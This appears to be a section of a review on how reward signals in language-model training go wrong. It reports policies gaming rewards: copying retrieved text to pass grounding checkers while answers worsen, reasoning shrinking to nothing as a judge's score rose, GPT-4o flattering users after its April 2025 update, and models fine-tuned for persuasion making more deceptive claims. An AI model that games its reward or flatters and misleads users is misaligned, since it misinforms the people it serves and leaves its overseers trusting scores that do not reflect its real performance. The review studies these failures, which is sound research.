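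The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judge calls, so the researchers arranged the responses in a ring and had the judge compare only neighbours, which took 16 calls. Each response came first in one comparison and second in the other, which cancels position bias.

The table shows how the policy's results changed from the version it started from.

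| Test | Change in points |
|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +13.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | +8.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | +5.8 |
| Following instructions in Indian languages | +4.4 |
| Mathematics | +2.7 |
| FLORES-IN (translation) | −17 |
| Extractive question answering, four tests | −24 to −38 |

Extractive question answering asks for a short span of text from a passage. The usual score, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the response's words that belong to the right answer, with recall *R*, the share of the right answer's words that the response contains:

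$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the right answer is two words and the policy gives only those words, F1 is 1. If the policy puts them in an eleven-word sentence, precision falls to 2/11 and F1 to 0.31. This happened to Evon. The right span appeared about as often as before, but the policy wrapped it in a sentence, which added a median of 9 to 17 tokens. The extra words would matter little to a person reading the answers, but a program that expected a bare span might fail.

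The decline in translation was more serious. On tasks that required English, the share of responses in the right script fell from 98.6 to 24.5 per cent, and the policy often copied the Indian-language source instead of translating it.

Raj and colleagues measured the losses against the model as it was before this stage of training, so the losses arose during this stage. When they moved the weights further in the direction that training had moved them, the loss on extractive question answering grew by about 36 per cent on average. Averaging the weights with those of the starting model recovered 41 per cent of the loss.

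None of this shows that the judge was the cause, because the reward also contained terms for script consistency, repetition and reasoning length. If the script term favoured responses in the same script as the prompt, it would have penalised a correct translation from Hindi into English, whatever score the judge gave. The report describes no run without that term. The judge is a more likely source of the added sentences, because it was trained on ratings of helpfulness, and raters often prefer a full sentence to a bare span.

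The released model shows that a policy can learn to answer in the wrong language even without a judge. Its rewards checked answers but did not require the right language on Indian-language reading questions, and the share of those questions it answered in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 per cent. A sibling branch trained with a reward for Indian-language instructions mostly kept to the right script, but other settings also differed between the two runs.

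That sibling, which later became the starting point for the judge-trained policy, learned a different habit. Its training environment always replied after one tool call, and it learned to make one call per turn. On a test that required several calls at once, its score fell from 69.5 to 0.5. It could still make the calls one at a time, since it made the missing call on its next turn in 95 of the 96 cases the researchers examined.

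Raj and colleagues repaired much of the damage to the judge-trained policy by distillation, training it to match the starting version's next-token probabilities on the policy's own responses. This recovered 81 per cent of the loss across six benchmarks and kept all of the gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of the gains in code and mathematics. Because the prompts included no translation or extraction tasks, the recovery suggests that the policy had kept those abilities and that judge training had changed only when it used them. The repair also had drawbacks, including a 4.8-point drop on school-level mathematics in Indian languages.

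### Reasoning that the judge did not receive

Evon reasons before it answers, but the judge received only the answers. Nothing in its verdicts directly limited how long the reasoning was, and the length drifted. Raj and colleagues tried three ways to control it:

- A bonus for the shortest reasoning in the group cut the average from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved.
- A target with penalties on both sides shortened the reasoning by 60 per cent and cost more than 25 points on AIME, a mathematics competition.
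- A penalty that applied only above a generous limit preserved the judge's score without pulling the reasoning towards a particular length. The researchers adopted this one.

The cause is clearer here than in the translation case, because the reasoning changed when the researchers changed the length term. The judge's score kept rising as the reasoning disappeared, so it did not counteract the length term, and a developer who monitored only that score would have thought the run was going well.

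They also tried to keep the policy's checkable skills by mixing in problems with known answers. They planned for 70 per cent of prompts to go to the judge and 30 per cent to programs that marked answers right or wrong. Their trainer discards groups in which every response gets the same reward. Since the judge had to rank one response above the other, none of its groups tied, but 35 to 49 per cent of the programs' groups did. If 42 per cent drop out, the programs' share of the remaining groups is

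$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.58}{0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.58} \approx 0.20$$

The judge therefore had more influence than the researchers intended. Replacing the discarded groups also made each step take 2.27 times as long, and the researchers stopped the run after 30 steps. On about 40 per cent of the checkable problems, the policy almost always succeeded or almost always failed, so choosing problems of medium difficulty would have avoided most of the waste.

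### Rewards that favour copying

Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents often use a judge to check whether the documents support the answer. Such a judge is convenient as a reward because it can work without a reference answer. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained policies on word-matching scores that take little compute and approximate these judges' criteria. The policies copied more text from the documents. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research papers, they averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the base model.

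Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). A controlled comparison over six random seeds gives stronger evidence that the reward caused the copying, since one version of the reward produced a copy rate of 0.99 and another 0.27. Accuracy counts only answers that a policy stated itself, so a response that copied the relevant sentence but never gave an answer was marked wrong. When a policy stated its answer before it started copying, the answer remained in the response. The drop in accuracy therefore mostly reflects missing answers and doesn't show that the policies had lost medical knowledge.

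A learned checker produced similar behaviour. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B using a 7-billion-parameter checker that estimates whether a passage supports a sentence. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the checker accepted. They tested the trained model on ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and have several short answers. *Exact match* is the share of those short answers that appear in the response.

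| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

The reward came close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. Pham and colleagues explain the incentive with a short formula. If copied sentences pass the check at a rate *s_c*, sentences in the model's own words pass at a rate *s_a*, and a fraction ρ of sentences are copies, the reward is

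$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one dataset, human labellers judged 1.9 per cent of copied sentences unsupported, compared with 12.2 per cent of the others. At those rates, increasing the copied share from 30 to 80 per cent would raise the reward from 0.91 to 0.96, even though the sentences that weren't copied would be no more reliable.

The evidence for a link to the reward is unusually good because the researchers measured the gap between *s_c* and *s_a* before training, confirmed it with two other checkers and with the human labels, and then saw the policy exploit it. The cause of the drop in exact match is less certain. A 14-word answer has little room for several short answers, so brevity may have lowered it more than copying did.

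Both penalties led to other problems. With a KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With a copying penalty, the policy declined to answer most questions, and two thirds of its sentences contained so little information that the checker accepted them based on the question alone.

Pham and colleagues' method gives credit only to sentences that the policy wrote itself, that add information beyond the question, and that the passages support. It also calculates an advantage for each sentence instead of for the whole answer. Over 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate of sentences in the policy's own words fell by 38 per cent, and the number of these sentences that the passages supported rose by 46 per cent. Two language models that compared whole answers rated the trained policies about the same as the starting models, so the clearest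 benefit was in reliability.

A checker's accuracy on held-out data may reveal little about problems like these. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used four evidence checkers as rewards for a medical question-answering policy. They found that the distribution of a checker's outputs during training, not its held-out accuracy, determined whether the policy could learn from it. This matches Razin and colleagues' argument that an accurate reward can still give the policy almost no gradient.

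### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. A change in reward signals contributed to these problems. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

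An example with invented scores shows how a new signal can do this while the old one stays the same.

| Response | Primary signal | User feedback | Combined 80:20 | Combined 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Training favours the frank response when user feedback has a weight of 20 per cent, but the flattering one when the weight is 50 per cent. The switch happens at about 44 per cent, so a developer who raised the weight gradually might see nothing wrong until it was close to that level.

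OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company says each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. It has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. A few days earlier, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The thumbs ratings came from people, and OpenAI does not say whether it trained a reward model on them. The case is therefore evidence about how a developer combines reward signals, and only indirectly about models that replace human raters.

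Later research makes it more plausible that the thumbs ratings contributed to the flattery in April 2025. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on a study in *Science* whose 2,405 participants consistently preferred models that validated them. Training a policy on such preferences would reward flattery, but we can't tell from the study how much the ratings contributed in this case.

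OpenAI's checks failed in a way similar to reward model benchmarks. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured approval, which the new reward also encouraged.

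A simulated audience can push a model in a similar direction. IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip* describes a Stanford experiment in which two models competed to write the more persuasive text. GPT-4o mini acted as the audience, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the winning texts.

| Task | Improvement | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Performance up 6.3% | Deceptive claims up 14% |
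| Elections | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3% |
| Social media | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6% |

The models had instructions to stick to the facts. The side effects are given as relative changes, so the largest may have started from a low level. The models learned by imitating winning texts rather than through RL, so the experiment is closer to repeated best-of-n selection than to the other cases here.

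### Preferences that reward models inherit

A reward model starts as a language model that already has biases, so a developer can introduce a preference without choosing any new signal. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about love and relationships.

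To rule out differences in training data, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. Reducing it substantially seemed to require about 100,000 pairs or more. Two public reward models trained with a different method still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. The same leanings appeared in the original language models' word probabilities, so they very probably began in pretraining.

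Christian and colleagues studied the reward models, and any effect on a trained policy is an inference. The mathematics of the KL penalty gives a rough idea of its possible size. If training reached its ideal result, each response's probability would be

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If a policy starts out equally likely to answer "love" or "freedom" and β is 0.04, a reward difference of 0.04 would ideally make the higher-reward word 73 per cent likely, and a difference of 0.2 would make it over 99 per cent likely. Real policies stop well short of this ideal, and most prompts don't call for a one-word statement of values.

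Christian and colleagues cite one study, by Murthy and colleagues, that tracked value trade-offs through RLHF. It found that differences between base models narrowed during training but did not disappear. The remaining differences could equally come from the policy's pretraining or the reward model's. Separating these explanations would require training the same policy with two reward models that differ only in their base model.

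This complicates Malik and colleagues' advice to build the reward model from the same line of models as the policy. The policy may learn better that way, but the two models would probably share biases, so the reward model would be less likely to correct the policy's.

Judges' scores also depend on style. AlpacaFarm's judges favoured long responses and text from their own underlying model, and QUBRIC's proprietary judge rewarded length during training. In online training, a judge's bias towards its own writing could affect the policy only if some of the policy's responses resembled that writing more than others did.

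### One rule alone and the same rule in a long list

A judge's strictness can also depend on how many rules a developer gives it at once. At Princeton University, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues tested six judges on 500 exchanges between users and AI models for *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026). They adapted 57 rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Each judge assessed every exchange both against all the rules in one call and against each rule in a separate call.

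Depending on the judge, between 65 and 79 per cent of the rules had significantly different violation rates when the judge was given one rule alone and when it was given the full list. Almost all of the shifts were towards leniency with the full list. In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI model's response suggests trying it for a few weeks and, as Liao and colleagues note, does not encourage the parent to contact a medical professional. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when given the full list.

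Within a single call, the judges' verdict on the whole list almost always matched their verdicts on the individual rules. The list had changed how they assessed each rule, so the problem was not simply a failure to combine their findings.

Liao and colleagues count a judge as inconsistent on an exchange when its verdict on the whole list differs from the strictest of its separate verdicts. The rate rose from roughly 10 to 30 per cent with two rules to 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Some increase would be likely even if the list had no effect on how a judge read each rule. If separate calls wrongly reported a violation 2 per cent of the time, independently for each rule, the chance of at least one false report among 57 rules would be

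$$1 - 0.98^{57} \approx 0.68$$

The rise therefore doesn't show that the full-list judgement is the wrong one. The rules have no official answer key, and judging each rule alone may be too strict. The shifts for individual rules are better evidence because they don't accumulate errors over the list.

The experiment trained no policies, so the effect of this leniency on a trained policy is an inference. Suppose two responses in a group of eight break a safety rule. A judge that checks only that rule gives both a lower score, and GRPO makes them less likely. If the same judge overlooks both violations when it checks the full list of criteria, the rule contributes nothing to the update. GRPO's comparison within the group can't cancel this leniency, because the leniency raises only the scores of the responses that break the rule. The nearest evidence from trained policies is in *From Judgment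 Quality to Downstream Utility*, where assessing all the criteria in one call did not usually produce the better policy.

Checking each rule separately takes a lot of computation. With 57 rules, a step with 1,024 responses would need 58,368 calls. According to Liao and colleagues, published methods for training on written rules usually reduce the number of calls by sampling a few rules at a time and combining the verdicts. They also tested remedies that take less computation than separate checks. Making the judge go through the rules one by one within a single call reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two. Training a judge to match the verdicts it gives when checking rules separately helped, and so did rewriting the rules to make their interactions explicit.

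### What developers say they use

Raj and colleagues chose a grader for each task by whether a program could check the result. Programs graded mathematics, multiple-choice questions and structured output, whereas the *DeepSeekMath* team had used a learned reward model even for mathematics. A judge graded open-ended helpfulness, which no program can grade. Raj and colleagues trained their released model only on the checkable tasks and kept the judge in the research branch.

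They also found that limiting the reasoning judge to 4,096 tokens lowered its JudgeBench score from 88.3 to 83.7, because the limit cut off some verdicts. They advise testing a judge at the token limit it will have during training.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes a mixture of signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. The company says it keeps experimenting with new signals and that each has its quirks. It does not say which signals come from programs, reward models or judges, or how much weight each receives.
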